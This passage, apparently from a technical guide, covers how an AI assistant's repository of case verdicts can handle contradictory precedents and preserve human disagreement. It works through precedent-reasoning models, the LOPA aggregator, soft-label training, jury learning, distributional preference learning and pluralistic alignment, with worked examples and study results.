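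| Grounds | The user may have no time to correct a wrong filing, and the crowd had not considered this |
| Dissent | Many users can't reach a lawyer before the deadline |
| Partly replaced by | Case 4 |
| Later verdicts that cite it | Two, both under review |
| Models trained on it | July version |

The joint panel adds Case 4 because users with no deadline would otherwise lose the guidance that Case 1 gave. In Case 4, the law is settled, no deadline is near and no minor is involved, and the panel chooses a specific answer. Under the result model, this restores guidance in the two situations that only Case 1 had covered. It does not contradict Case 2 or Case 3, because both of those users had a near deadline.

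The entry for Case 2 should link back to this record so that readers of either case can find the other. Each published version of the repository also needs a date or number, so that people can tell which verdicts the assistant was following when it answered a user in July.

### Testing whether language models recognise an overruling

A developer with years of unstructured records might ask a language model to work out which verdicts still stand. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on a legal version of this task, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full text of each later case, with a median length of 17,607 words.

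In the first task, the model had to name the overruled case or cases. In the second, it had to say whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, with "true", "false" or "unknown" as the options. The third used the reverse question, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
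|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of error in the first task. Some answers named only one of several overruled cases, which counted as wrong. Others named a case that the opinion only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it. When asked which case a 1914 decision had overruled, Flash-Lite named one from 1925.

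The two best models failed differently in the second task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, although it had often named the overruled case when asked directly, so much of its low score probably reflects caution. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. For a repository, the denials are worse, because an "unknown" can go to a human reviewer, while a wrong denial leaves an overruled precedent in use.

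The perfect scores in the third task are less impressive than they look, because the dates alone give the answer and a model that always said "false" would also get 100%. The test also left out later cases that discussed an earlier one without overruling it, so it doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly say that a valid precedent had been overruled.

GPT-5 did worse on older opinions. It correctly named the overruled cases for 82.5% of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35.3% of those before 1882, a sample of just 17. A repository's records will be in modern language and usually much shorter, which should make the task easier. The models tested also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

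The body that overrules a verdict knows which one it is overruling and can enter the case number in a few seconds, so even a much better model would be the wrong tool for new records. Models are more useful for old records that don't identify the overruled case. A program can reject any overruling the model proposes whose dates are impossible, and a person can check the rest against the text.

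## Deciding new cases while the contradiction stands

Rehearing a disputed verdict can take weeks, and some disputes never end. Meanwhile, users keep asking questions on which the stored verdicts conflict, and the assistant has to answer them.

### Allowing no new inconsistency

The reason model treats each verdict as a ranking of reasons. It normally allows a new decision only if the repository would be consistent with that decision added. Adding a decision can't remove an existing contradiction, so once the repository contains one, this test rejects every new decision. Cases 1 and 2 disagree about users with a near deadline, but their contradiction would also block any decision about a user with no deadline.

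Canavotto calls this result absurd and develops an alternative that Horty had sketched, in which a new decision must not add inconsistency. The verdicts in the invented repository already rank settled law both above and below a near deadline, so a new decision can rank them either way without adding inconsistency.

To check a proposed decision, a program looks for stored cases that conflict with it or support it. A stored case conflicts with the proposed decision if the two would contradict each other under the reason model. A stored case supports the proposed decision if it has the same verdict, its reason is part of the proposed reason, and it includes every opposing factor in the new case. The rule forbids a proposed decision only if at least one stored case conflicts with it and none supports it.

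Suppose the repository holds only Cases 1 and 2, and a new user asks a settled question, names their state and has a near deadline.

| Proposed decision | Supported by | Conflicts with | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answer, because the law is settled | Case 1 | Case 2 | Yes |
| Specific answer, because the user has named their state | None | Case 2 | No |
| Specific answer, for both reasons | Case 1 | Case 2 | Yes |
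| Referral, because a deadline is near | Case 2 | Case 1 | Yes |

The assistant may choose either verdict, but it may not give a specific answer merely because the user has named their state. The panel ranked the deadline above the named state in Case 2, and no stored verdict reverses that ranking, so recording this reason would start a new dispute. It would also allow either verdict for other users with an unsettled question, a named state and a near deadline, who must currently get a referral.

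The rule limits disagreements between reasons, but the number of contradictory pairs of cases can still grow. The new user's facts are the same as those in Case 2, so a specific answer would give the repository two cases with identical facts and opposite verdicts. A developer who tracks the number of flagged pairs should expect it to rise even if every new decision follows the rule.

### What contradictory precedents still require

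Canavotto proves that this rule always allows at least one decision, however inconsistent the repository is, and that precedent never requires both verdicts at once. In any new case, the rule requires a specific answer, requires a referral, or allows either.

*Inconsistent Precedents and Deontic Logic*, another paper by Canavotto, explains how inconsistent precedents can produce consistent requirements. For each verdict, the program checks whether stored cases support the strongest possible decision, which relies on every factor in that verdict's favour. If they support the strongest decision for only one verdict, that verdict is required. If they support both or neither, the assistant may choose either verdict.

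Cases 1 and 2 still require a specific answer in two of the 16 possible situations and a referral in six others. The contradiction leaves the choice open only in the two situations that both cases cover, so it need not make the rest of the repository unusable.

Canavotto gives a hypothetical example of people who want to move their tax residence abroad. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same kind of job, an equally short stay and a local bank account, and she won because of the job. These two decisions contradict each other under the reason model. Mr C also has a permanent job and a one-month stay in the new country, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose because Mr A's defeat still counts against him, while Mrs B's victory doesn't support him, since the house makes his case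 weaker than hers.

The method doesn't help when precedents support both verdicts. Canavotto writes that the model then "basically ignores the conflicting requirements" and allows either decision. Two users with the same facts could get opposite answers, and both answers would follow the rule. Something other than precedent has to settle the choice. Caputo writes that judges in this position turn to justice, equity, policy or principle. An assistant would probably turn to the developer's written rules, though the cases were often supposed to clarify those rules.

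A system could also require an explicit ranking of conflicting rules. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, use a logic in which an obligation follows only if every opposing rule either doesn't apply or ranks below another rule that applies. If nobody has ranked "settled law, so answer" against "near deadline, so refer", neither becomes an obligation. Whatever the system decides, users may want to know why. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, examine how to explain decisions made under Canavotto's rule as a structure of arguments.

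Canavotto also suggests comparing opposing decisions by counting the stored cases for and against each. One decision is better than another if fewer cases conflict with it and at least as many support it. With Case 3 back in the repository, a referral based on the deadline has one supporting case and one conflicting case. A specific answer based on the settled law has one supporting case and two conflicting ones, so the referral is better. But if the specific answer is based on both the settled law and the named state, Case 3 no longer conflicts with it, because the user in Case 3 hadn't named their state. The two decisions are then tied. Canavotto leaves open how to choose a verdict when comparisons give mixed results like these.

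### Counting precedents and weighing them

Morello and Ciabattoni adapt Canavotto's ideas to the result model, which needs no recorded reasons, and treat the problem as one of prediction. A stored case applies to a new one if it forces a verdict there by the a fortiori test. Their strict rule, the simplest, predicts a verdict only if every applicable precedent supports it, and abstains if the precedents conflict or none applies. Their majority rule predicts the verdict that more of the applicable precedents support, and abstains only if the numbers are equal. They prove that this is equivalent to choosing the verdict that conflicts with the fewest precedents.

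Counting gives every precedent the same weight, so Morello and Ciabattoni also measure each precedent's reliability. The program finds the other stored cases to which the precedent applies and checks whether each got the verdict the precedent supports. If nine did and one did not, the precedent's reliability is about 0.9. The measure builds on the idea of a precedent's "authoritativeness", which Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) developed in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, a paper on explaining the output of opaque classifiers.

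In the Bayesian version of the majority rule, the program counts each precedent's verdict with a probability equal to the precedent's reliability, and repeats the vote many times. It treats each reliability score as uncertain, more so if the score is based on three cases than on 300. This reduces the influence of poor precedents, but enough of them can still outvote a good one.

Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, replace the vote with a weighted sum called the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, or LOPA. Let *p* be the share of stored verdicts that are specific answers (S), *K* the number of applicable precedents and θ the reliability of each one. Then:

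log-odds of S = (1 − *K*) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + Σ log(θ / (1 − θ)) over the S precedents − Σ log(θ / (1 − θ)) over the R precedents

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and positive values favour S. Each reliability already reflects how common its verdict is in the repository, so adding up *K* of them would count that information *K* times. The term with *K* removes all but one of these counts.

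Suppose the repository holds equal numbers of both verdicts. Two S precedents with reliability 0.5 and one R precedent with reliability 0.9 apply to a new case. The term with *K* is zero because *p* is one half. Each S precedent adds log(0.5 / 0.5), which is also zero, and the R precedent subtracts log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Log-odds of −2.2 correspond to a 10% probability of S.

| Rule | Result |
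|---|---|
| Strict | No verdict |
| Majority | Specific answer, by two to one |
| Bayesian majority | Specific answer wins 30% of votes, referral 22.5%, and the rest are ties |
| LOPA | Referral, with a probability of 90% |

An S precedent with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss here, but two of them are enough to win both kinds of vote. They have no effect in LOPA. The table treats the reliabilities as known, whereas the full method draws many possible values for each and averages the results. In practice, a developer should also add a small number to both counts, because a precedent that no case has departed from would otherwise get an infinite weight.

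The formula assumes that the precedents are independent evidence once the right outcome is given, but similar cases rarely are. LOPA therefore first discards any applicable precedent if a closer one on the same side already covers its implications. This also shortens the explanations. LOPA cited an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, compared with 6.14 for the Bayesian majority.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) shows how a program can go wrong by multiplying many pieces of weak evidence. In one case at the European Court of Human Rights, a man's country had rejected his paternity claim as too late without considering the child's interests. A language model scored nine paragraphs of facts for how strongly they pointed to a violation of his rights. All nine scores were above 50%, and their average was 79%. The combined probability was 12%, although the court had found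 a violation.

The LOPA formula would give a similar answer, about 10%, if 90% of the court's cases ended in a violation. At that base rate, a paragraph scored at 70% counts as evidence against a violation, because 70% is below 90%. Several such paragraphs can outweigh the strong ones. A repository in which 90% of verdicts are referrals would have the same problem, since a referral precedent with a reliability of 80% would count against referral. In the court example, averaging the scores avoided the error.

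### The drug-stop experiment

Morello and colleagues tested these rules on 201 decisions from the American dataset on traffic stops and suspected drugs. The government won about 62% of the cases. Annotators had recorded which of 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour or a refusal to consent to a search, were present in each case. All 18 favour the government, so a government victory applies as a precedent to any case with the same factors or more, and a defeat applies to any case with the same factors or fewer.

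The researchers split the cases at random 30 times, each time using 80% to measure reliability and 20% to test. They compared the rules with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and always makes a prediction. Coverage is the percentage of test cases for which a method gave a verdict. The F1 score for an outcome is high only if the method finds most cases with that outcome and is usually right when it predicts that outcome. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes.

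| Method | Coverage | F1 on the cases it decided | F1 on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian majority | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

For the last column, Morello and colleagues assumed that the government won whenever a method abstained. The five scores are then within about 0.02 of each other, and LOPA leads the simple majority by 0.003. Each test set had only about 40 cases, so one different prediction could change the score for that split by more than 0.02. Averaging over 30 splits reduces this noise, but all the splits reuse the same 201 decisions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer one rule for its accuracy, but it shows that simple and explainable rules can match a random forest on this task.

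The strict rule scored best on the cases it decided and worst on the full test set, because it left the hard cases undecided. LOPA gives a verdict whenever any precedent applies, so the roughly 14% of test cases it left undecided had no applicable precedent. The strict rule abstained on a further 17%, which must be the cases with precedents on both sides.

Putting those conflicting cases to a vote was only slightly better than assuming that the government had won. In the last column, the strict and majority rules differ only in this vote, which raised the majority rule's score by less than 0.02. Abstaining may therefore lose little accuracy if the system falls back on a sensible default. Sending the cases to human review instead would take up reviewers' time. At the rate in this experiment, 10,000 user questions would produce about 1,700 conflicts, plus 1,400 questions without any precedent.

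A clear advantage of sending a case to a person is that the repository can improve. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system that records a contradictory case so that an expert can resolve the conflict and update the rules. But an assistant with a user waiting can't always abstain neutrally. In the invented repository, declining to give a specific answer and sending the user to a person is practically a referral. An assistant that abstained on every conflict would always follow Case 2, and Case 1 would have no influence on the disputed questions.

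Conflict between precedents is also an imperfect measure of doubt. LOPA gives a probability with each verdict, so a developer can make it abstain when its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiment, accuracy generally rose with the threshold. When Morello and colleagues set the threshold so that LOPA abstained about as often as the strict rule, it abstained on many cases where all the precedents agreed and still gave verdicts on some where they conflicted. A single unopposed but unreliable precedent may be a worse guide than a reliable one opposed by several weak ones.

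In one case that the motorist won, the recorded factors were nervous behaviour, refused consent, suspicious answers and "other". Three precedents applied. The government had won two of them, one with the first three factors and one with only nervous behaviour and suspicious answers, and had lost the third, which had all four factors. The majority rule predicted a government win by two to one. LOPA discarded the two-factor precedent because the three-factor one was closer to the new case. It then gave more weight to the government's defeat, which had the better record, and correctly predicted that the motorist would win.

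Morello and colleagues expect LOPA's advantage to be clearer on other data, because courts decided many of the borderline cases in this dataset for the government, which helps methods that lean towards the government. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet. The results may also transfer poorly to an AI repository, where factors favour both sides and the judges are often members of the public.

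### Whether reliability measures quality

In the experiment, a prediction is "correct" if it matches what the court did. Reliability suits that task well, because a precedent that courts usually follow is a good guide to what the next court will do. But an assistant's developer wants to know what the assistant should do, and a precedent's record is much harder to interpret for that purpose. Judges may have departed from the precedent because it was a mistake, or because it was right and most people disagreed.

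Suppose that after the panel's referral in Case 2, the crowd judges ten more users with near deadlines and chooses a specific answer for nine of them. Case 2 applies to all ten by the a fortiori test, so its reliability is 0.1. If the repository holds equal numbers of both verdicts, the LOPA formula counts Case 2 as evidence for a specific answer. If no other precedent applies, the formula gives a specific answer a probability of 90%. This is a reasonable prediction of the crowd's next verdict. But if the panel knew that courts rarely let people correct a late filing, and the crowd didn't, the formula treats an expert warning against a specific answer as a reason to give one.

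A good record can be just as misleading. If one crowd worker misreads ten nearly identical variants in the same way, each of the ten verdicts will look reliable because the other nine agree with it. LOPA removes overlapping precedents, which limits how many of them count in a new case, but those that remain keep their inflated scores. Narrow precedents may also look more reliable than they are because few cases have tested them.

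What a low score means depends on why the verdicts conflict, as two of the causes listed by Morello and Ciabattoni show. One is that a factor covers facts of very different strength, as "vehicle contents suggest drugs" did. A precedent based on strong signs of drugs may have been right but still score low because the factor describes its facts poorly. Another cause is that the case was borderline. A reliability near one half then describes the precedent fairly, and it makes sense to give that precedent little weight.

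When judges have different values, reliability mostly measures how popular a verdict is. In the earlier example of 100 cases with the same facts, 80 got specific answers and 20 got referrals. The specific answers have a reliability of about 0.8 and the referrals about 0.2, and the formula gives a specific answer a probability of 80%. That describes the judges accurately, but an assistant that always chooses the more probable verdict would never give a referral, so the 20 referrals would never change a decision.

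The drug-stop data have no dates, so a precedent's score counts every other case it applied to, including earlier ones whose judges could not have followed it. A repository that records dates could count only later cases, and could ignore departures by judges who never saw the precedent. It could also score the panel's verdicts against those of other panels, so that disagreement from a large crowd could not make an expert verdict look unreliable.

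A developer can test the assumption before relying on the weights. Reviewers would mix a sample of low-scoring precedents with a sample of high-scoring ones and ask the original judges to decide the cases again without seeing the scores or their earlier verdicts. If the judges reverse far more of the low-scoring verdicts and then keep to the new ones, low scores probably indicate mistakes. If they stand by both groups equally often, the scores measure agreement with other people, and weighting by them would favour the majority without anyone having decided that it should prevail.

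If the assistant's decisions were counted, each one that followed a precedent would raise that precedent's reliability and make the assistant more likely to follow it again. A small early advantage could grow into near certainty even if no person judged another case.

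## Keeping disagreement in the repository on purpose

All of these methods start from one verdict per case. Several people usually decide each case, but the entry keeps only the majority's answer, so much of the disagreement is lost. A developer can instead store every vote and use methods that learn from all of them.

### What a majority label loses

Suppose 100 people judge Case 1, and 60 choose a specific answer while 40 choose referral. The entry records only the majority choice, "specific answer". A case in which 98 of the 100 chose a specific answer gets the same label, so a model trained on the labels can't learn which question is disputed. If 50 questions split 60 to 40 like this, all 50 labels will be "specific answer", although 40% of the judgments were referrals.

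The label also doesn't show who the 40 people are. They may have nothing in common, or they may include nearly everyone in the group who has ever missed a court deadline.

It also doesn't show whether the majority would have minded the other answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of prompts, a majority of raters also accepted at least one response that a single-winner label would discard. If 90 of the 100 people would accept a specific answer in Case 1 and 70 would accept a referral, the conflict with Case 2 matters less than the verdicts suggest.

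### What an entry has to hold

An entry that preserves the disagreement in Case 1 might look like this, with a crowd of 25.

| Field | Entry for Case 1 |
|---|---|
| Votes | Specific answer 15, referral 10, with a separate line for each person |
| No vote | 3 more people skipped the question |
| Also acceptable | 7 of the 15 would accept a referral, and 2 of the 10 a specific answer |
| Judges | A code for each person, the same in every case, with their deciding body and relevant experience |
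| Reasons | Each person's reason, in their own words and as factors |
| Dissent | A user with a few days left can't correct a wrong filing |
| Where it holds | The general assistant, but not a legal-aid community's own assistant |

The codes let a developer see whether the ten dissenters in this case also dissented in others. The last field prevents false alarms between communities that each have their own assistant. If the system shows the dissent to a model, it should label the dissent clearly, because recorded verdicts strongly influence models' answers.

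Some courts already publish this kind of information. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) describes a dataset of judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers have also agreed on a format for ordinary raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose four datasets identify each rater by a code and list every rater's label next to the majority label and the overall distribution. The organisers put the raters' ages, genders and other personal details in a separate file, and a repository would be sensible to do the same.

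The "no vote" field matters because an abstention can otherwise look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion in only 184 of 1,677 passages and therefore looked like a strong dissenter. When the researchers counted only those 184 passages, the annotator's agreement with the others rose about fivefold. Part of the rise may have come from the choice of passages, since the other two annotators also agreed with each other more on those passages.

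### Training on all the votes

The simplest way to use the votes is to train on "soft labels", which give the share of judges who chose each answer. Let *p* be the share of judges who chose answer *c*, and *q* the probability that the model gives it. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ *p*(*c*) × log *q*(*c*)

With a majority label, *p* is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others. The table shows the loss for Case 1 under both kinds of label.

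| Model's probability of a specific answer | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 60–40 label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label, but with the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probability is 0.60.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on three datasets: pairs of sentences with 100 raters each, ambiguous images with 50 each, and requests rated for politeness by about seven people each. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the raters' votes on all three, reducing the KL divergence between them by 13% for the sentences, 32% for the images and 16% for politeness. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but these figures average about 20%.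 Accuracy at predicting the majority answer rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentences and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

Label smoothing is a standard way to make a model less certain without paying 100 raters. It moves a little probability from the majority answer to the others in every case. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tried five strengths of smoothing on the same sentence pairs. None of them improved the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement, which was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. Accuracy was about the same throughout.

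Soft labels also have drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studies Arabic comments that may be sexist, reports that soft labels improved the models' fit on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. A similar effect in a repository could make an assistant hesitate over questions everyone agrees on.

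Careless votes also become part of what the model learns. If one rater in ten clicks at random, a question on which everyone else agrees will look like a 95–5 split, while a 60–40 question will look like 59–41. Random clicking distorts clear cases most, by making them look slightly disputed. Asking some judges the same question again shows how much of the minority vote is noise. Researchers can also exclude unreliable raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports excluding 19 of the 123 people who rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Researchers need a measure of carelessness that doesn't depend on agreement with the majority, or they will exclude the dissenters as well.

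### How many judges a case needs

Most repositories could not afford 100 judges per case, and small groups of judges often miss disagreement among the public. If the public splits 60 to 40, three randomly chosen judges will be unanimous 28% of the time and five will be unanimous 9% of the time.

The number of raters needed depends on what the developer wants to know. In Kohli's experiment, about ten raters per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall distribution, but identifying the disputed items took 20 to 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 raters per item give a fairly reliable estimate of polarisation, and that some variability remains however many people vote. Comparing two models may take more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, on one measure, the best number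 of raters per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across conversations.

Comparing communities is harder still, because each needs its own sample. *GRASP* (2023) analyses D3, a dataset of judgements from about 4,000 people in 21 countries. At least three raters from each of eight regions judged every item. Three people are too few to show what a region thinks about one item, but a pattern over many items can show how the region tends to judge.

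A developer can save money by collecting votes in two stages. Five judges for each of 10,000 cases would cast 50,000 votes. If a fifth of the cases drew split votes and each went to 20 more judges, the total would be 90,000, compared with 250,000 for 25 judges on every case. About 9% of the questions that divide judges 60–40 would get five identical votes and miss the second stage, so some unanimous cases should go to it as well.

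Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on individual votes, showing each image with one rater's label at a time. This worked better than training on the distribution calculated from the votes when each image had only a few, and equally well when the full set was used. A repository that stored only percentages could still sample labels from them, but it would have no record of who cast each vote.

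### Modelling each judge and choosing a jury

A distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues present a method that learns to predict each rater's vote and lets the developer choose whose votes count. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item, from the item's text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to.
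2. Fill the seats of a jury, usually 12, by naming people or specifying groups.
3. Draw raters who fit the seats, predict each one's vote, and combine the votes.
4. Repeat the draw many times, return the median jury's decision, and report how many juries decided otherwise.

They tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The standard classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the new model reduced it to 0.65.

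Most of this method's improvement comes from information about individual raters, which weakens the objection that it stereotypes people by assuming that a Black rater or a lawyer will vote like others in the same group. Gordon and colleagues tested a version given only each rater's groups. Its average error was 0.81, which means group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement. In the 2025 competition, the winning team also found that examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a great deal and that demographic details made almost no difference, although another team did benefit from knowing nationality and ethnicity. These results are a reason for a repository to favour a consistent code and voting history for each rater over a list of demographic labels. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also observes that most work on giving language models a demographic persona simulates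 personas rather than modelling how real annotators disagree.

The choice of jury can decide the outcome. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier, and the 16 usable designs included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the training data implied. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, though the study does not show that the new decisions were better.

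Suppose that 70% of the crowd but only 20% of lawyers would choose a specific answer in Case 1. A jury of eight crowd workers and four lawyers would cast an average of 6.4 votes out of 12 for a specific answer. Replacing one crowd worker with a lawyer lowers the average to 5.9, which shifts the majority to referral. The developer still has to decide how much authority each group gets, but anyone can see the jury's composition and object to it. Gordon and colleagues also provide a way to calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

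The method needs many votes from each person. Every rater in the toxicity data had judged at least 20 comments, so an expert panel that has decided only a few cases would be difficult to model. The repository should also never store a predicted vote as if the person had cast it.

### Hidden groups in preference training

Many developers train assistants on comparisons, in which people see two responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns a score *u* for each response from these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* is:

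P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

The formula doesn't account for who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ordinary training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

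The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose judges compare a specific answer (S), a referral (R) and a follow-up question (F). Sixty per cent rank them S, R, F, and the other 40% rank them R, F, S. R wins the Borda count, although most judges rank S first.

| Response | Preferred to S | Preferred to R | Preferred to F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
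| R | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| F | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty per cent of the judges rank a specific answer above both a referral and a follow-up question, but the reward model gives the referral the highest score. If the developer had left out the follow-up question, which no judge ranks first, the specific answer would have scored highest.

Referral may be a reasonable compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer would have adopted it without knowing there was a choice. The method also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If the 60% falsely ranked referral last, its average would fall to 40% and the specific answer would win.

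Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on the applicants' comparisons would make the assistant mention the grant less, which would help the majority slightly and harm the students who depend on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking judges how harmful each response would be, as Feng and colleagues propose, would give a repository some of the missing information.

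Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each response. When a judge prefers *a* to *b*, the loss is:

loss = −log Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that something outside the text, such as the judge's values, affects the score. The spread does not shrink to zero with more data, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of examples.

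To test this, they combined comparisons that raters had judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, without marking which was which. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but 53% for the mixture, so the model's scores revealed the conflict even though nobody had labelled it. A repository that mixes crowd and panel verdicts without recording which body decided each case would create the same problem.

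The ranges can also guide decisions. When another version of the model scored each response by the low end of its range, it rated the unsafe response higher on 13% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Without this rule, the new models did slightly worse on safety than the ordinary one, so the improvement came from caution about disputed responses. In the invented repository, the same caution would favour referral whenever some judges strongly objected to a specific answer, so the panel would win most disputes whether or not it persuaded the other judges.

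Later training can still remove the disagreement. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that strong optimisation tends to concentrate an assistant's replies on a few high-scoring ones and amplify majority views. Some researchers therefore train several reward models, one for each segment of the population.

### Three forms of pluralism

None of these methods settles what the assistant should do with the disagreement it has learned. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three possible aims. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of acceptable opinions.) A "steerable" model adopts a particular view when asked. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

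The table applies these aims to users with the facts of Cases 1 and 2. As in the earlier example, we assume that 60% of people favour a specific answer in Case 1 and 65% in Case 2.

| Aim | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Specific answer, with the argument for seeing a lawyer first | The same |
| Steerable, crowd's view | Specific answer | Specific answer |
| Steerable, panel's view | Referral | Referral |
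| Distributional | Specific answer 60% of the time | Specific answer 65% of the time |

The Overton reply only looks neutral, because it gives a specific answer to users with a near deadline, and the panel thought they should not get one. Presenting every view works well when people disagree about what is true or wise, but less well when they disagree about whether to say something at all. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, which a reply could reduce by mentioning how much support each view has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for teaching a single small model to give several perspectives, so training for this aim doesn't need a very large system.

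Steering removes the contradiction within each view, because both users get the same kind of reply. A legal-aid charity could use the panel's view, and a general assistant could use the crowd's. Somebody has to decide which views are available, and Sorensen and colleagues note that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe. It is also hard to check that a model has really adopted a view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one area of organisational decision-making, models that differed widely in how faithfully they followed an organisation's values made about equally accurate decisions. A tester would therefore need to examine a model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

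Distributional pluralism suits simulations of public opinion much better than advice. If the assistant drew its replies at random, it would contradict itself across the two cases 21% of the time, as often as when one randomly chosen judge decides each case. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

Each aim also leaves open whose disagreement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that researchers always state whether they measure success against a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. "Matches the public" could mean something quite different if "the public" is tenants facing eviction rather than everyone who uses the assistant.

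### How well models predict disagreement

If models could predict how people would split on a question, a developer could collect far fewer votes. So far they do this poorly without human examples. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with 51,776 judgments of whether the writer had behaved acceptably. They asked language models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. When people mostly agreed, so did the models. Across all dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a mixed panel of models differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 where people were almost evenly split. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate did not help.

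Using people's reasons helped much more. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the written explanations into 60 types, such as honesty and autonomy, and calculated how often people mentioned each one on a given topic. Before each answer, the program randomly drew a few values, weighted by these frequencies, and prompted the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8. The frequencies came from explanations in the same dataset, so the improvement may be smaller for new kinds of questions, but the result is a good argument for storing reasons with votes.

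These models are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) reports that on 21 to 24 of 24 pairs of charts, frontier models were more certain than a human panel about which chart was better. A well-calibrated predictor would have been more certain than the panel on about 11.

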